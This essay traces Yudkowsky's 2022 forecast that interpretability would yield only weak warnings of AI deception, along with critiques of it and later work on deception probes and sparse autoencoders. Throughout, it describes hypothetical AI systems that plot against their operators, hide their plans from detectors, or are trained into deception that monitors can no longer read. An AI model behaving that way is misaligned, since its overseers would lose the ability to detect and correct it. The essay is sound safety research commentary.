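# Yudkowsky's "enormous inscrutable tensors" warning about interpretability

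## The passage and where it came from, 2019 to April 2022

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, published a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded. Three paragraphs near its start contain a forecast about interpretability (he used the older word, "transparency"), the effort to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal numbers. He predicted that this research would at best let somebody warn that a set of "enormous inscrutable tensors" might be planning to deceive its operators, but that nobody would know what to do about it and the company would carry on. He later used a similar phrase, "giant inscrutable matrices", which is better known.

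The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded, worked for years on the alignment problem, or how to build an AI that reliably does what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The main worry was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update.

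### Tensors, weights and gradient descent

A neural network takes in text or an image as a list of numbers and processes it through many layers of arithmetic to produce an answer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple function. The weights are fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. Programmers store both in tensors, which are blocks of numbers with any number of dimensions. A matrix is a two-dimensional tensor.

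The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, adjusts them. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error on a batch of examples, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After a very large number of these steps the network works, often extremely well, but it comes with no design document. The tensors are inscrutable in the sense that a programmer can read every number in them and still have no idea what any number is for.

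### Olah's case for looking inside

Chris Olah has spent most of his career learning to understand how neural networks work internally. He worked at Google Brain, led the interpretability team at OpenAI, and then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. He was working there when he gave the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). In it, he pointed out that networks could already do things that no human knows how to write a program to do. He said that if an alien organism with the same abilities landed on Earth, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it.

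*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019), gave the fullest early explanation of how interpretability would make AI safer. Hubinger cautioned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

Olah put auditing first among the benefits. Before deploying a model, its developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check what it had learned. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and train another. Hubinger called this a mulligan, the golf term for a second shot taken without penalty. The mulligan helps so long as the AI "isn't actively trying to deceive your interpretability tools". To test whether the tools were good enough, Olah's team played an auditing game. One researcher would secretly damage a network, for instance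 so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague had to find the change using only the tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Another hope was that engineers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. They might also use a network as a "microscope", reading off what it had learned about the world without letting it act. And they might reward a model for how it reached its answers as well as for the answers themselves. Olah and his coauthors had already recognized a danger in this last idea, which is that a model trained to look good through the tools may only look good. Yudkowsky's forecast later included the same danger.

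All of this depends on whether the tools can keep up with the models. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought that mid-sized networks were confusing because they lacked the capacity to form clean concepts. He expected stronger networks to be easier to read until around human level, after which their concepts would become increasingly alien. The evidence came mostly from image classifiers, and Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, did not find it strong. Filan granted that Olah's team had since published real findings about the insides of networks, but the team had got them by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to scale. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah put the largest circuit his field had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters (another word for weights), when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

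He was nevertheless optimistic, and he had fallback positions. The best outcome was complete understanding of a powerful system. Failing that, researchers might understand one part of it, enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch some problems with some probability and get their second shot. Or they might at least learn how common such problems were becoming as models grew, which would give society a fair idea of the risk. The least ambitious of these outcomes is not far from the best one that Yudkowsky would soon concede was possible.

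### What Yudkowsky was saying in late 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with invited, mostly anonymous participants. MIRI published the transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). Asked how he felt about the field of AI safety, he replied "Very grim" and assessed its researchers by name. He expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late". When the dangerous system arrived, he said, researchers would be saying "look at this interesting visualized pattern" about the key-value matrices in layer 47, when everybody needed to know "was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". (Keys and values are tensors that a language model uses to determine which earlier words bear on the current one.) His complaint was that a researcher can describe a pattern in a matrix correctly and be no closer to knowing what the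 system intends. But he then called Olah exceptional, because Olah was at least working on a path that led to something important.

The chat also contains the reasoning behind the last step of the 2022 forecast, in which the warning sign disappears. Suppose developers label the outputs of a fairly weak AI that look manipulative to them, then use gradient descent to remove such outputs. Yudkowsky compared this to training a young AGI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts. Its general skill at arithmetic would be deeper than this exception, so a much more capable version would probably work out the right answer anyway. In the same way, he argued, a general ability to model people and plan around them would overcome the training against manipulation, and a smart enough system would also see that it was useful to conceal what it was doing. By then the developers could no longer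 correct it, because they can only label an output as bad if they detect it and survive it.

One anonymous participant disagreed, arguing that a fault so basic would show up early, while systems were still simple, and that developers would be paying enough attention to catch it: "I think there will be signs beforehand." Yudkowsky did not really dispute that there might be signs, but he expected people to respond poorly to them.

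He spelled that out in written exchanges with other researchers that MIRI published later the same month. An undated compilation, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, collects the relevant parts. In an early period he called the Overt Plotting Phase, an AI visibly plots to take over and has not yet realised that it should hide this. By default, Yudkowsky wrote, the operators "smile to each other and come up with a rationalization" for going ahead, perhaps after training away the visible symptoms. Then the AI learns to conceal its plans, the symptoms stop, and the operators congratulate themselves: "Oh, yay, it stopped plotting". He also sketched a better version in which the operators get scared and back off, but it ends the same way because they cannot fix the system and somebody else goes ahead.

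### The passage, step by step

The April 2022 post covers all this in three paragraphs. Just before discussing Olah, Yudkowsky writes that MIRI failed to solve alignment and at least knows it, and that the proposals of Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, have no chance of working in time. He then writes that "at current rates of progress", Olah's work will "at best" allow somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to give "a highly speculative warning" that the tensors "might possibly be planning to start trying to deceive" the operators. The repeated hedging is deliberate. In this scenario, somebody has a tentative reading of a possible plan to start deceiving, but nobody has caught the system doing it.

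Olah had imagined an audit before deployment, with time to do it properly. In Yudkowsky's scenario, engineers recompiled the system three weeks ago, it has been training for 20 days, and its design is so new that the tools may not work on it. He then describes a worse case, in which the attempt at a warning fails because the latest tensors are in a slightly different format and there is no time to adapt the method.

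Management asks what to do. Whoever found the sign has to answer that there is no known fix, since seeing that a system may be planning to kill you does not tell you how to build one that won't. This is where Yudkowsky and Olah really disagree. A mulligan is useful only if the developers can do something different the second time. If they discard the model and train its successor by the same method, on Yudkowsky's view they should expect the same problem again, possibly in a form that is harder to see.

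In Yudkowsky's story, management keeps the project going for three reasons. It is not certain that the intention was really there, or that the AGI would follow through. Other AGI projects are close behind. And if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything about it anyway. Better interpretability would help with only the first of these. A more convincing warning would not slow the competition, and it arguably makes the fatalistic excuse more tempting. The story ends with the sentence "Pretty soon that troublesome error signal will vanish." Yudkowsky does not explain why here, but his remarks from the previous autumn offer two possible causes. Training may remove the symptom, or the system may learn to hide it.

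The passage makes four claims, and they can be right or wrong separately:

1. The warning will be weak. Interpretability will yield, at most, a speculative reading of what a model may intend.
2. There will be no known remedy. Detecting the problem will not tell anyone how to build a system without it.
3. Management will continue with the project, for the three reasons above.
4. The warning sign will then disappear, though the danger will not.

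Yudkowsky gave no date or probability for any of them. The claim about the weak warning is also conditional, since it assumes that interpretability keeps advancing at its early 2022 pace. A company might stop even without a remedy, or find a remedy and reasonably carry on, and in either case the later steps of the argument would not follow.

A later paragraph addresses readers who hope that management might listen after all. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Yudkowsky writes, Facebook AI Research (the lab of what is now Meta) would destroy the world about a year later. He put a question mark after "year". In a longer version from the September chat, DeepMind develops the technology first, Anthropic perhaps holds back as well, and within two years or so the technology reaches Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code. This forecast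 is separate from the one about management, and darker, because one company's good decision would only delay the disaster.

### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky uses Olah as his main example of work worth doing, so none of this is an attack on him. Without Olah, he writes, it would be much more likely that nobody even tried to read an AI's plans out of its tensors. If humanity is going to die, he thinks it would be "a better look on our tombstone" if somebody had warned the managers and they had come up with "totally reasonable reasons to go ahead anyways", and better still if the warning had been stronger.

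Yudkowsky measures "dignity" by humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% takes the odds from about 0.0010 to 0.0020, a gain of almost exactly one bit. Raising it from 50% to 66.7% takes the odds from 1 to 2, which is also one bit, though the increase in probability is more than 160 times as large. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he jokes about a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", with the percentages rounded to whole numbers.

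The scale is meant to keep people working when their efforts can't visibly change the outcome, and it does that well. It is less reliable as a guide to choosing between gambles. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But the average of its log odds is about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the guaranteed 0.5%, so anyone maximising expected dignity would choose the option with the lower chance of survival.

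### Whether it was a joke

The post came out on April Fools' Day. (Some copies are dated 2 April, but an imagined questioner in the text gives the date as 1 April.) Yudkowsky plays on the date in Q6, the last question he puts to himself, which asks whether it is all a joke. He answers "Why, of course!" and then adds that the post is rather a preview of what he might need to say later, if things really got that desperate. Many readers could not tell what to make of this.

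Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, clarified which parts of the post were jokes in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. As far as he knew, there were only two: the title, since thinking that doom is likely isn't a strategy, and the answer to Q6, since it half pretends that the rest is a joke. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual colloquial style, so a figure like "0%" was not strictly literal. The forecast about interpretability was therefore sincere. Bensinger also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and that its staff were not all as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. He had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five researchers who replied put the risk of catastrophe at 66% to 98%.

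## How the passage was restated, quoted and disputed, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, Yudkowsky made much the same case at greater length in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", his numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Points 25 to 33 concern interpretability. The first three correspond to the April passage, but he changed the part about management.

In point 25 he repeats his 2021 complaint about visualized patterns, and writes that we have no idea what is going on inside a network's "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors". This is harsher than his April prediction that Olah's methods might at best produce a weak warning, because it gives them no credit at all. A LessWrong commenter later objected to such statements, arguing that one could honestly call the progress insufficient, but not say that researchers knew nothing about AI internals. The commenter was right,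 since Olah's team had by then explained some small circuits in detail.

In point 26 Yudkowsky supposes that the tools work, and that developers catch a system planning to kill them while it is still too weak to do it. They still don't know how to build a stronger system that isn't planning the same thing. In the April story management ignored the warning, but this time DeepMind refuses to run the system, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. The argument now depends on close competitors that nobody can stop, rather than on managers who make excuses. In an earlier point he says he expects such competitors because graphics chips are everywhere, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and two years after the leader can destroy the world, five other groups can too.

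Yudkowsky thinks a remedy is possible. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he argues, they will have to find the methods in time and get them right on the first attempt that could kill everyone.

Point 27 gives a mechanism for the vanishing error signal. Suppose developers have a detector that gives a model's activations a score D for bad thoughts, and they add this score, weighted by λ, to the training error L. Gradient descent then minimises L + λD, and it will lower D in any way that works. It may remove the bad plan, or it may keep the plan and change how the activations represent it, so that the detector no longer responds. Nothing in the formula favours removing the plan. Yudkowsky grants that such training partly selects for better thoughts, but it also partly selects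 for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

The remaining points go beyond the April passage. Yudkowsky argues that a very capable AI will consider options its operators would never think of, that they will not be able to trace the consequences of its plans through the real world, and that its concepts may be too alien to translate. Point 31 is an argument for interpretability, because a system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to mislead people, so they can't rely on its behaviour to learn what it intends.

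### From tensors to matrices

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote of "enormous inscrutable tensors" twice, both times about a future system that somebody is trying to read in a hurry. His June list has "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors" in point 25 and "giant inscrutable matrices" in point 26. In 2023 a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, 1a3orn, began an essay called *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* by noting how common the shorter phrase had become on the site. 1a3orn's example, a block of 4096 × 512 × 1024 numbers, has three dimensions and is strictly a tensor, so the April wording was more accurate.

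The words also came to be used differently. Yudkowsky wrote of "tensors" in a forecast about a warning and what people will do with it. "Giant inscrutable matrices" became a general complaint about deep learning, and people who repeat it may not have the story about management in mind.

### Who quoted it

Writers on interpretability often argued with Yudkowsky but rarely quoted the passage. The April post drew more than 500 comments, and the most prominent exchange was about morale. The commenter AI_WAIFU rejected "dignity" as a goal because it felt like giving up, and others discussed which attitude would keep people working. One reader wrote that the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, and that they should therefore try to solve alignment themselves.

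Evan Murphy, whose 2022 survey covered seven best-case scenarios for interpretability, quoted Yudkowsky on Olah, but from the 2021 chat ("far too little done far too late"). Murphy thought the words might mean either that the research is futile or that it needs much more money and many more people, and his survey explores the second reading. He also independently raised a worry found in the April passage, that the tools lag behind because the newest models often have designs that interpretability researchers have not studied yet. He was more hopeful about remedies. He wrote that interpretability could never be a complete solution by itself, but that all 11 of the alignment proposals in an earlier survey by Hubinger needed it to work.

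Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (June 2022) does not quote the passage either, although he thanks Yudkowsky for comments on the post. He reaches two of the passage's claims independently. He writes that if developers found deception and changed their training to avoid it, they would have no reason to believe the deception had gone rather than become undetectable. In a footnote, he adds that transparency would not help if it only revealed humanity's chances without giving anyone a way to change them.

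Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's long critique of interpretability, from August 2023, draws on the June list instead. He cites points 27, 29 and 33 as reasons why advanced AIs will be hard to read, and says he has tried to refute them and mostly failed. But he uses them to argue that researchers should move from interpretability to prevention and coordination, an approach Yudkowsky had little hope for in 2022. Segerie's reason is that enough coordination would keep everyone alive, while no amount of interpretability would. He also doubts the first scene of the April story. He thinks that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, its researchers would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting.

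### Whether seeing the problem helps to fix it

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, made a similar argument about remedies shortly before the April post, while discussing a list of possible uses for interpretability. He wrote that if an audit of a finished model finds that the model is fine, the developers could have skipped the audit, and if it finds that the model will kill you, you don't deploy it and somebody else destroys the world. He preferred to use the tools during training, where they might get rid of the deception, which is the use Yudkowsky attacked in point 27.

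Olah's mulligan avoids training against the detector because the developers throw the flagged model away. But another participant in Shah's discussion pointed out that successive attempts are not independent of each other.

How much an audit helps depends on how often training produces deceptive models. In an invented example, an audit catches 90% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If a training method produces a deceptive model one time in five, a model that passes the audit has about a 2.4% chance of being deceptive (0.02 out of 0.82), down from 20%. If the method always produces deceptive models, developers will need ten attempts on average to get one that passes, and that one will be deceptive too, so the audit has not helped. When Yudkowsky says there will be no remedy, he is in effect saying that developers will be in the second situation, which they could not easily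 detect from the audit alone.

Hubinger proposed a way to address this problem with a tech tree of eight levels, which run from explaining individual parts of a model to training deception out of a model that is trying to hide it. An important requirement along the way is that a tool should be robust to training. If a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this, the model should actually have stopped caring about gold coins. In 2022 he called progress on even the easiest version of this robustness "essentially nonexistent". A year later, Segerie put the whole field at about the second level.

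At the seventh level, Hubinger wrote, tools could identify deception in a model that was actively evading them, but would not necessarily let anyone remove it. He thought this would be harder than making tools robust to gradient descent, a simple process that works in small steps, because a deceptive model can plan. It might decide to behave well until something very strange happens, and hardly think about deception in the meantime.

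So Hubinger suggested stopping one level lower and looking for something that must come before deception, such as planning far ahead. Developers could train that out while the model was still honest, so they would not have to correct one that was already deceiving them. This does answer the claim that nobody will know a remedy, though in 2022 it was only a plan. It also works only if deception requires the precursor. Hubinger acknowledged that the check would miss a model that became deceptive in some other way.

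### Sudden or gradual progress

Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. In 2019 a sceptic complained of a wave of optimism about interpretability and asked for somebody to defend it. Shah agreed that interpretability tools were unlikely to be enough if AI made a sudden jump in ability, or if people wanted a proof of safety. But he argued that if progress was gradual, people should expect to need ordinary engineering practice, and that tools for looking inside the system are one of the most obvious things to try. Engineers can normally find a fault in one version of a machine and correct it in the next without a complete theory of how the machine works.

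Paul Christiano challenged the same point in his reply to the June list on 19 June 2022. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they could learn nothing about it from experiments and failures beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Christiano also expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. If he was right, the person who found the warning sign would have a weaker system to experiment on and considerable help from AI.

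Yudkowsky answers in the June list that some problems will not appear at all in systems too weak to be dangerous, because a system seriously considers overthrowing its makers only when it expects to succeed. Other problems, he argues, will appear early, go away after a first patch, and return in a more capable system. He adds that if abilities grow quickly, many safeguards may fail at about the same time. Yudkowsky disagrees with Shah and Christiano about how much a strong system's faults will resemble a weak one's, and these arguments do not refute their view. Where the resemblance is close, a speculative warning about an early model is useful for identifying faults to fix.

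### Whether the matrices are to blame

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn disputed the idea that researchers should abandon deep learning for something easier to understand, arguing that they probably can't. Every general intelligence we know of, in animals or machines, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, and decades of work on other designs produced nothing comparable. Among such systems, a network made of matrices is unusually easy to study because its units work in step and anyone with a copy can read every number. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection could be a massive undertaking.

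On this view, the model is hard to interpret because of what it has learned. A system that predicts all human writing has to represent almost everything people write about, and 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any system that did this as well as the language models of the time would be just as hard to interpret at first. The word "inscrutable" describes the observer's understanding. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions inscrutable, but Kepler found his laws in them.

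This is a good argument against using the phrase to suggest a permanent mystery, but it barely weakens the April forecast. Yudkowsky was predicting what people would manage to read in time, and 1a3orn concedes that the lack of a clearer alternative could be very bad news for anyone who expects AGI soon. Yudkowsky also attributed the problem to more than matrices. In point 33 of the June list, he says nobody knows what the language model GPT-3 is thinking, partly because its contents are probably so alien that people could not understand them even if they could see them.

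Peter Park raised a different doubt in *The limited upside of interpretability*. He argues that the interaction between an AGI and its surroundings may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict the outcome faster than letting it happen. If so, the best way to learn what the system will do in a particular setting is to run it there, which is too dangerous if the system might kill its operators.

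### Whether a clear warning could move governments

Shah did see a way for an audit to help without a technical remedy. The developers could show their evidence to everyone else and buy time, or even bring about a worldwide agreement not to build AGI. He was doubtful because people had to be undecided about the danger, the evidence had to convince most of them, and the extra time had to make the difference. A year later he thought he had undersold auditing. He wrote that companies that know a competitor audits its models deeply may worry less about what it will release and feel less need to race.

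Others in the discussion split along the lines of the April story. One suggested that the other major laboratories would take it seriously if a laboratory announced that a particular design kept producing unsafe models. Another expected companies to ignore any scheming short of a workable plan to kill many people, or to "fix" it by adding the detector's output to the training loss and deploying the model once the loss fell. This second prediction is almost the same as Yudkowsky's sequence, and includes his mechanism from point 27.

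In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known version of the hopeful view. He argued that because nobody can see inside the models, it is hard to find solid evidence of dangerous intentions and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them. Better interpretability would change that. But he also wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and a manager who believes this already has one of Yudkowsky's three reasons for carrying on.

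In the June list, Yudkowsky said that restraint only delays the disaster unless progress in chips and algorithms halts worldwide. MIRI later made such a halt its policy, and by 2024 it was giving priority to an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. A convincing warning would clearly be useful to anyone pursuing that goal, even if nobody could repair the system that prompted it.

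### Soares and the 2025 book

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares accepts the usual worry that training an AI against deceptive thoughts may also train it to evade the tools that detect them, leaving it "illegibly deceptive rather than non-deceptive". But he considers another problem more central, and illustrates it with a story in which operators train a young AI not to have deceptive thoughts. They set it to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step towards enhancing human brains. The AI gets better at finding ways around obstacles in general, and its operators' supervision is one of those obstacles. It arrives at deception through a series of ordinary problem-solving steps, none of which looks deceptive.

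Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would help the AI with its task. Because this is a fact about the AI's situation, a good problem-solver will keep discovering it no matter how often its makers suppress a particular thought. An interpretability tool could then describe each step correctly and still give no warning.

One reader replied that this AI was doomed from the start because it applied its intelligence to the bacterium and none of it to being honest. The reader argued that an AI that also had an explicit wish to be helpful and act with integrity, and endorsed that wish on reflection, would use its intelligence to protect both. This seems a fair description of a solution, but somebody would have to know how to give an AI such a wish. Yudkowsky had argued in point 17 of the June list that there was no general way to put a chosen property inside a network or to verify that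 it was there.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to interpretability in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a section of its online supplement called *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they answer no. They were responding partly to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told the US President and the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. In 2025 Nanda wrote that he did not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to yield highly reliable ways of checking that a superintelligent system is safe, though he still thought interpretability was worth having as one layer of defence among several.

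Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves as fans of interpretability research and say they once urged a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. For comparison, they cite Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. But Deep Blue only played chess, and nobody has built an equally legible program that can hold a conversation, as one would expect from 1a3orn's argument.

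The supplement also restates the claim that people who can see what an AI is thinking may still be unable to change it into what they want. Yet in its best example, seeing what a model was thinking did lead to a repair. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. They looked at which parts of the model had been most active and found some associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When they suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who was watching, started applauding because he had never seen anybody directly debug a language model's thought.

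He also notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. A more important difference from his 2022 scenario is that the Transluce researchers knew the correct answer, so they could check at once whether the repair had worked, and the model had no reason to hide the mistake. Engineers who suspected a model of planning to deceive them would have neither advantage.

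## What examining a model's internals could show by 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that a warning drawn from a model's internals would be "highly speculative". By 2026 researchers had detectors that reduced a model's activations to a single deception score, with measured error rates. How much to trust such a score depends on how the detector works, what its makers tested it on, and how common deceptive models are.

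### Turning activations into a signal

The simplest detector is a probe. When a model processes a word, the activations in one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, a. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, sums the results and adds a constant b, giving a score s = w·a + b. It raises an alarm if s passes a threshold. To find the weights w, researchers need examples already labelled honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common recipe. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, then give it the same sentence about the blue whale in both cases. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction, and training adjusts the weights to detect that difference.

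A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the 2025 Amodei essay quoted earlier, explains that most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. The autoencoder approximates the activations, a, as a sum of "features", a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern and each f is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that pattern is present. In a common version, training minimises |a − Σfᵢdᵢ|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second pushes most of the f's to zero, so that any one word activates only a few features. A person or another AI then names each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

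Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized commercial models. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch what happens. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This test is better evidence than the feature's name because it shows the feature affects what the model does.

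Sparse autoencoders have done less well in direct comparisons. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried to use them to spot harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team moved its effort elsewhere. The test did not involve deception by a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent gain from adding them to simpler methods. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. If an auditor searches a list of features for "planning to deceive" and finds nothing, that is therefore very weak evidence that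 the model is not planning to deceive.

### Catching lies that researchers planted

Nearly all the published accuracy figures come from models that researchers told, trained or pressured to deceive. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason at length. This fits Olah's hope that stronger networks would be easier to read, at least up to a point. But the team also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. They found about 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones, so a single probe detects only part of what distinguishes a deceptive answer.

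A probe can also score well by detecting the wrong thing. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on instructions to be honest or dishonest and another on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues retested both probes and other earlier ones. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

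The table gives some of their results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more honest than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| What researchers trained the probe on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
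| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first test, every false answer follows a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", so a probe can score well just by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after that prompt, two of the older probes in the table scored below chance. In the last test, they asked the model for a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put its answer in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", followed this instruction, but the true one, "(13)", did not. All the older probes in the table tended to rate the false answer as more honest. Apparently they had learned to detect obedience, because the honest answers in their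 training data usually followed instructions too.

That confusion might even help catch a model that lies against its instructions, but not one that lies because somebody told it to. The new probe did much better, but its makers chose its training data to remove these particular confusions and expect that others remain.

Detection is harder in less artificial settings. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether a probe could identify runs in which AI agents using software tools falsified something under pressure that the researchers had arranged. The probe separated these runs from others with a high AUROC of 0.979. But with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even a 2% rate adds up in long tasks. If false alarms were independent, a 50-turn run without falsification would have a 64% chance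 of at least one.

The probe in that experiment also judged the agent, Google's Gemini, from the activations of a different model. The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations they could inspect. This shows that a second model can represent the fact that a transcript contains a falsehood. It is weaker evidence about whether Gemini's own activations would reveal a plan that had not yet appeared in the transcript.

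Anthropic has also run a blind audit, which is the closest thing to Olah's auditing game on a modern language model. In Amodei's account, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This was harder than sorting honest sentences from false ones, because the auditors weren't told which flaw to look for. Unlike the developers of a new model, though, they knew there was a flaw to find.

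### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, generously, that a detector catches 95% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 5% of 10,000 models are deceptive, it flags 475 of the 500 deceptive models and 95 of the 9,500 honest ones, so a flagged model has an 83% chance of being deceptive (475 out of 570). If only 1% are deceptive, it flags 95 deceptive models and 99 honest ones, and the chance falls to 49%.

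The detector is equally good in both cases because an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 95, the ratio of the detector's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, whatever the odds were beforehand. Nobody knows those prior odds for the next frontier model, so two engineers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model is probably deceptive.

At 49%, nobody could be certain the intention was really there, so the first excuse in Yudkowsky's story would be true. It would still be a bad reason to carry on, because a roughly even chance that a powerful system is deceiving its makers is alarming. To be 95% sure, starting from 1%, developers would need evidence that multiplied the odds by about 1,900. Two alarms from detectors like this one would be enough if their errors were independent. Alarms from two probes that both mistake obedience for honesty would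 provide much weaker evidence.

Real detectors may provide much weaker evidence. If the *AgentDecept* figures were rates for whole models, an alarm would multiply the odds of deception by 28 at the looser threshold and by only 19 at the stricter one. A 1% chance of deception would then rise to 22% or 16%, respectively.

### Why planted deception may be a poor guide

All these calculations assume that the error rates hold for the model under test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet check this, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a system's attempt to give someone a false belief in order to get something.

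Misleading behavior can involve different amounts of planning. A stick insect misleads predators just by looking like a twig. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, perhaps because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs to change what the other players believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player, so its activations may have little in common with those of a model planning to deceive its developers.

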